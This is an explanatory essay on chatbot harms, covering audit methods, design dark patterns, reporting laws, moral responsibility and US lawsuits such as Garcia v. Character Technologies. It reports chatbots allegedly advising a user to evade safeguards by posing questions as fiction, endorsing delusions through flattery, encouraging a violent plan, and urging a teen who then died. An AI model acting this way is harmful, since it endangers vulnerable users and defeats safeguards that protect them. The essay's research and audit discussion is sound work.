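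What ChatGPT told her is still disputed. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) summarises a magazine article alleging that the chatbot described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. The article does not describe its sources. If the allegation is true, any reader could have seen that those replies were harmful, and the case is less about a slow build-up than the monitoring record suggests.

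### How outsiders find harm

One method is to open test accounts under false identities. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The group also sent 60 harmful prompts through OpenAI's interface for software developers and rated 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. This second test was larger but less realistic, because the model was given no sign that the user was supposed to be a child.

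Two other American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tested longer conversations. In 2025 their researchers spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI's chatbots through accounts registered to children, and counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The testers chose what to say, so this is not the rate an ordinary child would have experienced. The test did show that the company's safeguards for minors were easy to get past. Character.AI has since closed open-ended chats to minors, so the result no longer describes its service.

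Such audits are becoming harder to do well. OpenAI now tries to predict whether a user is under 18, so a tester who gives a child's date of birth but writes like an adult may be testing how ChatGPT treats adults. Still, a test account is one of the few ways to examine the whole product, including age checks, crisis messages and reminders to take a break.

Donated conversations are more realistic, although neither the 19 people in the delusion study nor WildChat's users are typical. But WildChat lets outsiders compare companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They compared their ranking of the models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long test conversations about high-stakes misbehaviour. For the 11 models that appeared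 in both rankings, the two methods put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

The agreement is surprisingly close for such different tests, and Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency to behave safely that also affects how models behave in rarer situations. Alternatively, both tests may mostly measure common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. The judge model may also have been biased towards OpenAI's models. Replacing it with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but the older model could share that bias.

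Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the judge, the average error in predicting real rates of misbehaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An outside auditor can therefore detect a flattering reply about as well as the company can, but has more trouble telling whether the model doubted what it was saying.

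Incident databases collect published accounts of harm. The Tumbler Ridge entry in the AI Incident Database, for example, reproduces OpenAI's letter to the minister. Such entries preserve evidence and help researchers notice when the same failure recurs in different products. They can't be used to calculate a rate, because they depend on what journalists and others choose to publish. The database will include a killing but probably not a case in which someone loses their friends over two years because they depend on a chatbot.

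Lawsuits can reveal chats and internal records that volunteers are unlikely to donate and companies are unlikely to publish. The complaint in Raine v. OpenAI, over a 16-year-old's suicide, alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. But each side selects the excerpts that help it, and a settlement can end the case before the rest becomes public.

The most direct method is to get the data from the company, but even a regulator may struggle to do this. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating the Tumbler Ridge case and ordered OpenAI to produce certain documents. In October 2026 OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Users' privacy is a real obstacle to handing over conversations, but it is a weaker reason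 to withhold totals, such as how many accounts the reviewers considered for referral and how many they rejected.

### Auditing the design

Some causes of harm can be found without reading any conversations. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties organisation, reviewed chatbot designs for dark patterns, which are deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) lists 37 such patterns in five groups. The researchers started from hundreds of existing lists of dark patterns in websites, games and other technology. They removed the patterns that could not apply to chatbots, worked out how the rest might appear in one, and looked for examples in current products.

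| Group | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Data and memory exploitation | Sharing data by default; making an account hard to delete |
| Informationally misleading design | Claiming to be a therapist; sycophancy |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | Prolonging conversations; game-like rewards |
| False social and emotional connection | Simulated vulnerability; emotional language that encourages attachment |
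| Incentivised and coercive monetisation | Pressured selling; opaque advertising |

The list shows what to look for, but not how common each item is. Some of the effects on users are hypothetical, and some examples come from the researchers' own prompts, which might produce different replies if repeated.

A chatbot's manipulative reply may come from the model's training without anyone having planned it, whereas somebody decided where to put the button on an ordinary website. Joshi and colleagues include such patterns anyway because they judge a design by its effect on the user. They also observe that platforms differ in which patterns they show, which suggests that companies' choices matter even when no designer wrote the reply.

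Monitoring messages would miss some of these patterns. A classifier that reads transcripts won't detect that the memory setting is on by default or that the button for leaving is hard to find. The recommended remedies are also mostly design changes. Companies should build natural breaks into conversations, show people how much they use the chatbot, keep simulated emotion off unless users turn it on, and not use emotional attachment to sell things.

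### Reporting and access rules

Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a developer's duties to its users include monitoring for harm across all of them. The law is narrower and mostly requires companies to report particular numbers and events.

California's SB 243, as enacted in October 2025, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Since 1 January 2026, operators have needed a published protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

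From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The first count will therefore cover 2026.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. For the same 100,000 users, the first classifier in the earlier table would produce 1,134 referrals and the one with the stricter threshold would produce 140, although 150 people are at risk in both cases. A high number could mean that a chatbot attracts distressed people, makes them worse, or has an oversensitive classifier. The number would be more informative if operators also had to report how many alarms reviewers had checked and how many of those were correct.

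The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Serious incidents include those that lead "directly or indirectly" to a death or to serious harm to someone's health. The Act's voluntary code of practice suggests that companies file a first report within 10 days of learning that their model was involved in a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to health, including mental health. A separate article sets similar deadlines for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but these usually don't include ordinary chatbots.

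The definition covers suicides and delusions because it includes harm caused "indirectly". But the reporting deadlines suit incidents that happen on a particular date, which doesn't fit a user who becomes a little more dependent each month. A company also must report only the harm that it knows about and suspects its model helped to cause, so a company that monitors less will have less to report.

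Researchers' access depends on a different law, the Digital Services Act. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request unpublished data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to the public, including risks to minors and to mental well-being. The rule covers only services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated, so it applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot, or a service it belongs to, is designated. Researchers must also explain why they need the data and how they will protect it. To study harms that build up over months, they would need to request individual users' histories, which are the most revealing records and the hardest to share safely.

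## Moral responsibility of developers and users

The companies that run chatbots already hold the conversation histories that researchers have to apply for, and they can change their products overnight. But users help to write those conversations and decide whether to continue them. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), a group of ethicists at Oxford and elsewhere, argue that the companies are nevertheless morally responsible for some of the resulting harms. Their argument has three steps:

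1. A party is morally responsible for a harm if it contributed to the harm, had enough control to reduce the risk, and could reasonably have foreseen harm of that kind.
2. Companies that build and run chatbots meet all three conditions for some harms.
3. The companies are therefore morally responsible for those harms.

The first step is too broad. A carmaker contributes to road deaths, controls the design of its cars and knows that people will die in them, but few would blame it for a death in a car that was as safe as anyone could reasonably expect. The argument also needs the condition that the company failed to take reasonable steps. Voinea and colleagues include this condition when they describe a duty of care and say that no company has to eliminate every risk, although their abstract omits it. Without this condition, the argument shows that a company should have to explain itself, but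 not that it deserves blame.

### Novels, games and chatbots

In 1774, Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a novel whose hero kills himself. Afterward, there were reports of more suicides among young men. Voinea and colleagues consider why an AI company might bear more responsibility than a novelist.

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Fixed | Partly fixed | Written in response to the user |
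| The audience's part | Interprets the story | Acts within the rules | Helps to create the story |
| Natural stopping points | Chapters and an ending | Levels, in many games | Few or none |
| Creator's control after release | Almost none | Updates | Updates and changes during a conversation |
| What the creator can observe | Very little | Players' behaviour, mostly in aggregate | Individual conversations |

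Voinea and colleagues argue that responsibility depends more on control after release than on control over the words. Judged only by control over the words, a chatbot company would be less responsible than Goethe, because he chose every word of his novel and nobody at the company wrote the replies that Nora received. But Goethe could not alter the copies people had bought or find out which readers were in trouble. Replika's maker, by contrast, reduced its chatbots' erotic role-play after noticing that they were sexually harassing users.

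Voinea and colleagues also blame the design of companion chatbots for blurring the line between fiction and reality. The chat window looks like the apps people use to message their friends, and the chatbot may tell a user that it missed them. They presume that companies do this deliberately to keep users engaged, but offer no internal evidence. Their argument doesn't depend on the motive, because a company can foresee the effect of a design whatever its reasons for choosing it.

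The comparison with fiction fits some companion users. One woman, Ayrin, set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo and said she didn't believe he was real, though his effects on her life were. The comparison doesn't fit Nora, who isn't pretending anything, but the points about control and foreseeability would apply to her chatbot even if nobody thought of it as a fictional character.

### When nobody can predict the reply

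It may seem unfair to blame a company for a reply that nobody there could have predicted. The best-known version of this objection is in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Traditionally, the operator is responsible for what happens if a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine has a flaw. This division does not fit a machine that learns, because its behaviour comes partly from experience that neither of them chose. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a child. The parents only switched it on, and the manufacturer never programmed it to gallop. If nobody had enough control over the dog, nobody is responsible for the collision, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

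The responsibility gap is narrower for chatbots. The robot dog rewrites its own program in the family's home, whereas a commercial chatbot's underlying model usually stays the same until the company updates it. OpenAI could not have predicted each flattering reply from the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, but it withdrew that version within days.

Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argue that people can be responsible for harm even if they had no control at the moment it happened. They imagine a driver with epilepsy who knows that a seizure is possible, drives anyway, then has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver could not steer during the seizure but had chosen to take a known risk. Similarly, a company that knows its chatbot sometimes endorses delusions cannot excuse itself by saying that it didn't choose the words.

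But the driver's blame depends on more than knowledge. A driver whose medication has prevented seizures for years, and whose doctor has approved driving, seems much less blameworthy. The three-step argument leaves out the condition that taking the risk must be unreasonable. Lauwaert and Oimann also apply their reasoning mainly to users, such as the occupant of a self-driving car. For chatbots, that would put the focus on the user, but the company usually knows far more about the risks.

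They accept that a responsibility gap can remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm. That might excuse a company for the earliest delusions linked to chatbots. OpenAI could hardly use this excuse after 2025, when it publicly acknowledged that an update had reinforced users' negative emotions and began estimating how many users showed signs of psychosis.

Lauwaert and Oimann also doubt that a responsibility gap would matter much, since engineers can fix a fault even if no one deserves punishment for it. This argument is less convincing for slow harms, because engineers can fix only the faults they find, and a company that expects no blame has less reason to look for them.

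### Knowing the rate but not the victim

A company may know roughly how many users will come to harm without knowing which ones. Matthias dismisses such knowledge in a footnote about lifts, calling a statistical fact "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". A failure rate doesn't explain why a particular lift failed, but people can deserve blame for accepting a known rate of harm, just as a drunk driver can deserve blame for endangering others without knowing whom they will hit.

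Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 people a year, and a cheap change would prevent 400 of those harms. The company is to blame for not making the change, even though nobody can say which 400 people it would have protected. It is therefore easier to show that the company behaved badly than to show that its failure harmed a particular person, which requires evidence of how likely the failure is to have caused that person's harm.

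A different problem is that chance can affect whether people blame a company for harm. In a hypothetical case, two identical users, Ana and Bea, send the same chatbot the same messages on the same evening. Both write that their medication may be part of a plot. By chance, the chatbot suggests that Ana call her doctor but tells Bea that her suspicion makes sense. Bea stops taking her medication and ends up in hospital. The company treated both women the same way, but only Bea's family is likely to blame it.

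Philosophers call it moral luck when we judge people for something that depends partly on factors beyond their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* suggests that if a dog runs into the road in front of only one of two drivers, we are reluctant to blame one more than the other. *Moral luck* (Nagel, 1976) discusses drivers who have neglected their brakes. If only one of them meets a child in the road, people tend to judge that driver more harshly, although both were equally careless.

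The most sensible answer separates the company's blame from what it owes. The company deserves as much blame for exposing Ana to the risk as for exposing Bea, but it may owe Bea help or compensation that it does not owe Ana. Bea was no more foolish than Ana, so her bad outcome is no reason to blame her more.

Luck matters less for a large company than for its users. If 100 million people each run an independent 1 in 100,000 risk of harm, the company should expect about 1,000 cases, with a standard deviation of about 32. Unlike a careless driver, who may never hit anyone, a careless company with that many users will almost certainly hurt some of them.

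### The user's choice and the company's many hands

In *Generative AI Considered Harmful*, an early paper about ChatGPT, Fischer (2023) places responsibility on companies, not users, but also observes that such systems generate nothing until someone interacts with them. A user who decides to continue contributes to what follows, but so does the company.

How far that decision excuses the company depends on what the user could see. Nora returned to the chatbot several times by choice, but she never decided to build a case against her colleagues. One companion user interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) said that the chatbot tried to stop them "less and less" as a conversation went on, and found it hard to believe that its developers were unaware of this. This is the user's inference, not evidence of what the company knew. But if safeguards do weaken as a conversation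 goes on, a user who persists is responding partly to the product.

The study describes an "accountability vacuum" in which companies profit from emotional engagement and leave users to answer for the harm. Ghosh and colleagues use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a similar problem, in which the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Some of the interviewed users complained that companies' interventions had themselves hurt them, so the users did not simply want more intervention.

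Many people within the company contribute to a chatbot. Lauwaert and Oimann compare such cases to the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what. This differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible.

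The GPT-4o update is similar. Outsiders cannot divide the blame among the employees who trained, tested and approved it. But the company had the testers' warning and the power to delay the release, so it can be responsible even if no employee deserves much blame.

### Developers as trustees

In August 2026, Lange proposed a basis for responsibility that does not require proof of harm. The law holds trustees to stricter duties than shopkeepers because trustees manage money for people who cannot easily check their decisions. Lange argues that developers are in a similar position towards long-term users, because developers control a chatbot's training, personality and memory, while users rely on the chatbot and cannot inspect it.

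Lange argues that these duties arise because a chatbot built for advice or companionship presents itself as acting for the user and invites reliance. By designing it this way, the developer undertakes to act in the user's interest, even if its terms of service deny it. Power over someone is not enough to create these duties, since employers have power over their employees without being their trustees. Four duties follow from the developer's undertaking, and the table gives illustrative breaches.

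| Duty | What the developer must do | Possible breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty | Not put its own interests ahead of users' | Rewarding flattery because it keeps people subscribed |
| Care | Look for harms that users cannot see, and respond | Never checking whether delusions grow over months of use |
| Candour | Tell users what they need to know to protect themselves | Changing a companion's personality without notice |
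| Good faith | Change the product only for purposes users could reasonably expect | Redesigning it around the company's own view of how people should use it |

A developer that lets its interest in engagement shape a chatbot's replies wrongs its users even if no one is harmed, just as a trustee who invests the trust's money in her own business breaches her duty even if the investment does well. Lange says the developer must stop the activity if it can neither remove this conflict of interest nor keep the conflict from affecting its decisions.

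Lange treats satisfaction ratings differently from engagement figures. Relying on ratings is at first a failure of competence, because they are a poor guide to users' interests. It becomes disloyal if a company knows about the problem but doesn't fix it because doing so would reduce engagement. By that standard, OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings to train an update to GPT-4o looks more like incompetence than disloyalty, since the company withdrew the update once it recognised the problem.

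The duty of care is the most relevant to slow harms. A user who reads one exchange at a time may not notice a drift over months, but a developer can see it by comparing many users' conversations. A developer that could have looked and did not has breached this duty. Otherwise, a company might escape responsibility under the foreseeability condition for harm it had avoided learning about.

However, the developer's advantage is only partial. The developer can see that many users are following the same path, but relatives may be better placed to see that one person has changed. Nora's sister noticed a problem that nobody at the company had noticed. Lange cites work by Moore and colleagues as a sign that monitoring is feasible, but they studied people already known to have been harmed, not millions of ordinary users.

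Monitoring also means surveillance, and Lange acknowledges that the duty to know gives developers more power over users. A company could instead design a system that it cannot inspect and claim to be protecting privacy. Lange would accept this if privacy was the real reason, but not if the company wanted to avoid knowing about harm. Documents might reveal the company's motive, but it can easily have both motives. Lange also wants independent reviewers to judge how much monitoring is reasonable, and wants them to have access to the company's monitoring systems and cost estimates.

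Paternalism is a harder problem. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant disagree with users more often because it believes this is good for them. The developer expects to lose engagement, and announces the change and its reasons in advance. Lange still considers this a breach of good faith, because users had not authorised the company to impose its view of what is good for them. Yet the duty of care may require a developer to make a flattering chatbot disagree more.

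By contrast, Lange's imagined developer has found no pattern of harm, so the answer depends on whether a habit such as deferring to a chatbot counts as harm, and on who decides. Lange suggests independent review and, where possible, letting users choose between versions. Offering that choice is a way to respect most adults, but someone with a delusion may pick the version that agrees with them.

Khan and Pozen raised objections to treating digital platforms in general as trustees. Their objections include platforms' deep conflicts of interest, the difficulty of enforcing duties to so many users, and the danger that the trustee label will displace stronger regulation. Lange also responds to these objections, limiting the duties to extended use and presenting them as an addition to regulation. The duties would still cover a very large group, because it includes people who have used a general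 assistant for months with their own custom instructions.

### How much responsibility the user bears

An adult who understands a risk and takes it anyway bears much of the responsibility. Suppose a chatbot praises a man's business plan but tells him plainly that it knows nothing about the local market. If he invests his savings without asking anyone else, the loss is largely his own fault. He would be less to blame if the chatbot had hidden its uncertainty or had been flattering him for months. A warning when he signed up would make little difference because, as Lange notes, people forget such warnings or assume they don't apply to the current conversation.

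Xu and colleagues warn that a user's agreement does not prove a free choice, because people who have gradually handed their decisions to a chatbot may still be entirely satisfied. The warning is fair, but a company that took it too far could dismiss anything an adult said about their own interests.

Children bear less responsibility than adults because they are less able to judge the risks. Xu and colleagues argue that the greatest danger to children may never produce a warning sign, because it comes from thousands of ordinary conversations that shape what they expect from relationships. A company that knows, or should know, that a user is a child therefore needs to take more care from the start. Parents have duties too, but they can supervise only the chatbot use they know about. Children's responsibility increases gradually with age, since a 17-year-old can usually understand more of the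 risk than a 10-year-old.

A person in psychosis may be unable to assess the belief that the chatbot is reinforcing, so it makes little sense to blame them for failing to reject it. The example of the driver with epilepsy suggests a possible exception. Someone who learned from an earlier episode that long nights with a chatbot make them ill may have some responsibility if they start again while well. But the heavy use may itself be an early symptom. The company can do better because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a system can recognise that affirming a belief in persecution is unsafe without determining whether the user has psychosis.

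Users who deliberately defeat a safeguard usually bear more responsibility, because they know the company was trying to stop them. Their state of mind also matters, so a healthy adult who tricks a chatbot for fun is much more responsible than a suicidal teenager who says a question is for a story. Developers should expect the story excuse and still have a duty to guard against it. If the chatbot suggests the trick, the user is less to blame for getting past the safeguard, but that does not reduce their blame for planning to hurt someone.

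When the victim is someone else, the user cannot claim to have put only themselves at risk. Voinea and colleagues mention a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth after an AI companion encouraged his plan. If a user like this understands what he is doing, he bears the main responsibility despite the encouragement. But his guilt doesn't excuse the company, because the victim never agreed to any risk. If he is psychotic, he may bear almost no blame, but that does not automatically increase the company's blame, which is still limited to what it could reasonably have prevented.

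### What a deployer adds

Sometimes one company, the developer, trains the model and another, the deployer, builds a product with it. For example, the maker of a companion app might license a model and add a personality, a memory and daily notifications. Lange assigns each duty to whoever has the relevant control, so the developer is responsible for its training objectives, and the deployer is responsible for monitoring and product changes if it controls them. The two companies share responsibility for anything they control jointly.

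A deployer can create risks that the developer's tests would miss, for example by instructing a model to act jealous when the user mentions friends. But a developer that knowingly licenses its model to companion apps should expect long, intimate conversations and test how the model behaves in them. Splitting the work between developer and deployer can also leave neither with all the relevant information, because the developer may never see the conversations and the deployer may not know how the model was trained.

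On some services, users create characters for other people to talk to. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, found that they disagreed about whether to blame unpleasant conversations on the platform, the character's creator or themselves. Like novelists, creators can foresee some effects of the personality they write, but they generally cannot monitor strangers' conversations or intervene in them. Their main duty is to take care over what they write, while the platform keeps the duties that come with monitoring and control.

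### Putting numbers on causal shares

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, score how critical a cause was to an outcome. A factor that did not cause the outcome scores 0. Otherwise,

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this factor. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each winning voter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote could matter, so each voter scores 1/6.

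Suppose a woman develops a delusion because she is isolated and a chatbot agrees with her, and removing either factor would have prevented it. Each factor then scores 1. Now suppose the chatbot and an online forum persuaded her at the same time, and either alone would have been enough. Each makes a difference only if the other is absent, so each scores 1/2. The scores add up to 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so they cannot be shares of a fixed total.

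The Shapley value, a method from game theory, assigns each factor a share of the harm. It introduces the factors one at a time in every possible order, records how much each one adds to the harm, and averages those amounts for each factor. Suppose 1 in 100,000 people develop a delusion when they are not vulnerable and the model they use is not sycophantic. The rate per 100,000 is 10 with vulnerability alone, 2 with a sycophantic model alone, and 40 with both. Together, the two factors account for 39 extra cases per 100,000.

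| Order | Added by vulnerability | Added by the sycophantic model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability first | 9 | 30 |
| Sycophantic model first | 38 | 1 |
| Average | 23.5 | 15.5 |

Vulnerability gets about 60% of the excess and the model about 40%. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) use the same method in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* to divide a group's blame among its members. They require that the shares add up to the group's total blame, that relabelling the members makes no difference, and that nobody's share shrinks when their contributions grow. Only the Shapley value meets all three requirements.

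The result still depends on what the sycophantic model is compared with. Suppose the alternative is a well-designed chatbot that lowers the risk for vulnerable people from 10 to 6, and the other three rates stay the same. Vulnerability then accounts for 21.5 of the excess and the sycophantic model for 17.5. All these risks are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

### Why a causal share is not blame

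Users are not to blame for the 23.5 cases attributed to their vulnerability, because nobody chooses to have a psychotic illness. The developer is not automatically to blame for the 15.5 cases attributed to the model either, and would deserve no blame for them if it had taken every reasonable precaution. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes a framework in which causation is only one of nine factors that affect responsibility. The others include knowledge, intent, capability and foreseeability.

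Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate score called the degree of blame. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations a person considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10 if they think the bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle.

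On Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame, a doctor who did not know that a drug was dangerous for a patient with high blood pressure would score 0. The score is much higher if it is based on what the doctor *should* have known. The same choice between actual and expected knowledge matters for a developer that never looked for slow harms, and Lange's duty of care is a reason to judge the developer by what it should have known. But even this score is not a full moral judgement, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions someone could have taken.

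A causal share can also understate what a company could prevent. With the first set of invented risks, replacing the sycophantic model would reduce the rate among vulnerable people from 40 to 10 per 100,000, preventing 30 cases, nearly twice the model's share of 15.5. If the company knew this and could have replaced the model cheaply, it is to blame for each of the 30 cases it failed to prevent, even though vulnerability also contributed to them.

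Who should pay for a harm is a separate question from who is to blame for it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes earlier research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harms caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. Some courts divide a loss into percentages under comparative fault, but those percentages follow legal rules and need not match anyone's causal share or moral blame.

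## Legal duties of the companies that build chatbots

A court has to find that a company broke a legal duty before it can divide a loss between the company and a user. In the United States, most of these duties come from tort law, which covers civil injuries, and from consumer protection law. Judges and legislators developed both with cars, drugs and advertisements in mind. So far, lawsuits over chatbot conversations have produced many allegations, several settlements and a few early rulings on which claims may go ahead.

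### What a plaintiff has to prove

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains a typical set of claims. Tech Justice Law is an advocacy organisation that represents many of the people suing OpenAI. Lines accuses OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, each under both negligence and strict liability, and of unfair competition and negligent undertaking.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | Difficulty with a slow harm |
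| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and this caused an injury | Showing that the company should have noticed a change spread over months |
| Design defect, consumer-expectation test | The product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect | Few people know what to expect from a very long conversation |
| Design defect, risk-benefit test | The design's dangers outweigh its benefits | Finding a safer design to compare it with |
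| Failure to warn | The company did not disclose a risk that it knew or should have known about | Showing that the user would have heeded a warning |
| Negligent undertaking | The company took on the job of protecting someone and did it carelessly | Showing that the careless protection made things worse, or that someone relied on it |
| Deceptive marketing | The company misled consumers about the product | Few, because the claim concerns the company's own statements |

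A company that took reasonable care can still lose a strict liability case, because strict liability depends on the product, while negligence depends on how the company behaved. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) quotes John McGinnis, a law professor who argues that strict liability for AI could leave society worse off by discouraging systems whose benefits are mostly invisible to courts. The risk-benefit test partly answers him because jurors have to consider the benefits, although they see the injured plaintiff and not the users the chatbot helped.

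California's two tests for a design defect come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a construction loader. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* rely on one of them, the consumer-expectation test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). This test works well for shocking replies, because nobody expects a homework assistant to help with a suicide plan, but poorly for dependence, because people who pay for a companion app expect to grow fond of it. California courts also apply the test only to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience.

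Under the risk-benefit test, a California plaintiff has to show that the design caused the injury, and the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. In many other states, the plaintiff keeps that burden and must identify a reasonable alternative design.

A warning has to match the risk, so a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes may prompt users to check its facts but doesn't warn them that they might become dependent on it. In April 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco, observed that failure to warn depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. He made the remark in a procedural ruling described in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. On that reasoning, a company that knew its chatbot flatters people would not automatically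 be treated as knowing that it can worsen a psychosis.

Negligent undertaking applies to companies that monitor conversations, because a company that scans messages for suicide risk has arguably taken on the task of protecting users. A company that avoids monitoring because of this possible liability can still face an ordinary negligence claim for failing to monitor.

Some interaction harms may not count as injuries. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes *De Leon v. DraftKings*, in which a federal court in New York dismissed claims over gambling addiction because the state's product liability law requires physical injury. Under that rule, Nora, who stopped confiding in her sister and may have damaged her career, would have no product liability claim.

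### What a safer design would be

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its own design, like one cracked bottle among a million sound ones. Most chatbot users never receive a bad reply either, but everyone using the same version talks to the same model. The model that told Bea her suspicion about her medication made sense also advised Ana to call her doctor. If the model is defective, the defect lies in how often it gives bad replies and to whom, which is a matter of design. A plaintiff could still allege a manufacturing defect when a reply breaks the developer's published rules for the model, but a court might well reject this because the model that wrote the reply was no different from any other copy.

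Under the risk-benefit test, a jury would compare the model with a version the company could have released instead. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the easiest example because OpenAI restored the previous version within days, which shows that a less flattering alternative existed and was practical. However, the coordinated California cases concern GPT-4o as a whole, according to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*, and the rollback helps only plaintiffs whose injuries trace to the few days when the update was in use.

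Because a chatbot's replies vary, a safer design usually reduces a risk without removing it. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 30 users in a million, and a safer design would harm 20. The safer design would have spared one in three of the people harmed, which is too few to meet the civil standard of proof (more likely than not) without further evidence, such as a transcript. If the safer design would harm 10, it would have spared two in three, and the statistics alone could be enough.

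Tests give some idea of how much companies can reduce chatbot failures. In *SAFE-Teen*, adding safety instructions cut overall failures by about two fifths and those involving emotional dependence by nearly three quarters. The test measured failures with simulated teenagers, not injuries, but the change required little more than a few sentences of text, so a company would find it hard to argue that it was too expensive.

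A company could more plausibly argue that a safer design has drawbacks, since ending every conversation about suicide might leave people alone in a crisis, and turning off memory would also erase warning signs. The jury would have to weigh harms to different people, with little good evidence on either side.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first prominent American ruling on these questions came from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order contains no finding about what caused Setzer's death.

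Garcia alleges that Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to characters imitating figures from *Game of Thrones*, one of which asked him to stay faithful to her. He became withdrawn, left his basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character. A therapist who did not know about the app thought the cause was social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the character what she would say if he could come home to her right now. The character urged him to, and he killed himself moments later. The same reply could have been an ordinary line in a romantic role-play with a different user.

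The defendants argued that the app is not a product. Conway disagreed in part, treating it as a product so far as the claims arise from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She let every claim proceed except intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

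The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller defend the rights of young male customers. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output is speech. She wrote that the defendants had compared it to video game characters and social media without explaining how it resembled them.

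*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls Conway's analysis cursory and notes that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling. *Watters v. TSR* (1989), a precedent cited in Conway's order, supports these critics. In that case, a federal court in Kentucky gave First Amendment protection to the game *Dungeons & Dragons* in a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide. The critics are probably right that a written conversation is speech to the person reading it, whoever or whatever wrote it. That would not necessarily defeat the whole case, because a claim that an app failed to check children's ages is not about the content of any message.

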